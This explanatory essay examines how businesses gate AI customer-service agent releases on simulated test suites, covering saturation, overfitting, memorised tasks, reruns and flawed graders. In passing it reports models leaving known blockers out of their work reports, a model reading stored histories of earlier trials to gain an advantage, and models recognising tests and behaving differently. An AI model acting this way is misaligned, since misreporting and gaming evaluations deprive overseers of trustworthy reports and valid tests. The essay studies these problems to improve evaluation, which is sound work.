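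OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November 2026 even though it had found that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this "blocker deception", and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But when OpenAI found that they had become easier to manipulate into giving harmful help, it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. It is unclear whether the GPT-6.2 workplace tests include a simulated user, so their scores are poor evidence of how the models would deal with a customer who answers back.

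OpenAI paused the deployment of a long-running model after it misbehaved in internal use, then built new tests from the failures. It found that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This is some of the best evidence that passing a test can carry over to real work, although OpenAI also improved the model's training and monitoring at the time.

### How a gate stops working

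A saturated suite, one that every version passes, can catch regressions but can't show whether a new version is better. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, an AI code review company that was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because its single-attempt tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. A saturated suite also makes a team overconfident about requests it doesn't cover. OpenAI has dropped two of its tests for malicious instructions hidden in documents or tool results because recent models saturate them, and Sierra has released a new version of its public benchmark about once a year.

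Developers can also tune the agent to the simulator without meaning to. They read the failed transcripts, adjust the prompt and rerun the suite until the agent passes, and the agent adapts to customers who are polite and volunteer every detail. To detect this, the team can hide a third of the tasks and a second user model from the developers and use them only for release decisions. Similarly, when OpenAI tests resistance to manipulation, half of the attacks in each fixed test come from an attacking model that it didn't use to produce training data. If the score rises on the visible tasks but not on the hidden ones, the improvement is probably not real. Each decision based on the hidden tasks reveals a little about them, so the team has to replace some of them regularly.

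Training on public tasks has the same effect on a larger scale. A business usually can't find out whether a model saw the public airline tasks in training, but it can test for this by changing the rules. If the policy's cancellation period changes from 24 hours to 12 and the agent still applies 24, it is probably working from memory. Unpublished tasks that the business wrote itself are a safer basis for a release gate. They also need to be run in isolation from one another, because in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the stored history of earlier trials.

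A model may also recognise a private test as a test. If a model reasons about how it will be graded on a test, OpenAI's system card suggests treating that test much like one the model saw in training. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

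A team can defeat a gate simply by rerunning a failed suite until it passes. A version with a true success rate of 80% has a 19% chance of reaching 43 passes out of 50. With three attempts, the chance of reaching 43 at least once is 47%. Only a technical breakdown should justify starting again. If the team wants more evidence after a narrow failure, it should add the new trials to the old ones and judge the total.

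Sometimes a model fails a release gate because the test is faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found tasks that were impossible to reproduce exactly, unclear instructions, and a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After fixes to the test and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. A gate at 50% would have blocked a model that could do nearly all of the tasks. If an answer key contradicts the policy, developers also have a reason to teach the agent to break the rules.

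### The case against gating on simulation

The economic objection is that a gradual release may make the full suite unnecessary. In the shop example, if the shop tried the release with 5% of customers, the fault would reach only three people a day and cost $75 a day. Even if the shop took ten days to notice, it would lose $750 instead of $6,000, and preventing that loss would not justify the $540 run.

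But the trial also costs the shop $190 a day, because the other 95% of conversations go without the improvement. If a good result in simulation lets the shop end the trial three days sooner, the simulation run pays for itself. With 100 conversations a day on the new version and 1,900 on the old one, the shop would need about 415 conversations on the new version, or just over four days, to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85%. That assumes someone can tell which conversations succeeded, but conversations with real customers have no answer key. Some harms are also just as severe in a small trial as in a full release, such as the agent revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner.

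Another objection is that testing before release should use real conversations rather than invented ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. OpenAI used it to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and registered the predictions before release. Over several models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. When the rate of a behaviour changed substantially from one model to the next, this method predicted the change better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real conversations (5.4%), whereas it recognised almost all conventional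 tests.

This is a serious alternative for a company with a lot of traffic, and it has a record of checked predictions, which simulated customers lack. But it can't replace simulated customers for most customer-service agents. A new service has no conversations to replay. The method also generates only one reply, so it can't show whether a customer ends up with the right refund. OpenAI found that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve its estimates, but it was counting unwanted behaviours, for which one reply may well be enough. The worst predictions were off by a factor of about ten, and the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

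*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measured a gap between simulated and real customers, which is the most fundamental reason to doubt the score. A constant bias cancels out when a gate compares two versions with the same simulated customer. But the bias may not be constant if a change affects how many questions the agent asks, so for such changes the trial with people is more important than the full suite.

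A simulated score can also be too low. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents built on six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. The study used long safety tasks rather than customer conversations, but its results suggest that a business can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points, and that some of the releases a gate blocks would have been fine.

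Given these doubts and the small samples, a team can reasonably stop a release when the simulated suite turns up a confirmed severe breach, a task that has gone from always passing to always failing, or a very large drop in the score. A drop of a few points is a reason to read transcripts and extend the limited trial, but it seldom justifies holding the release by itself.
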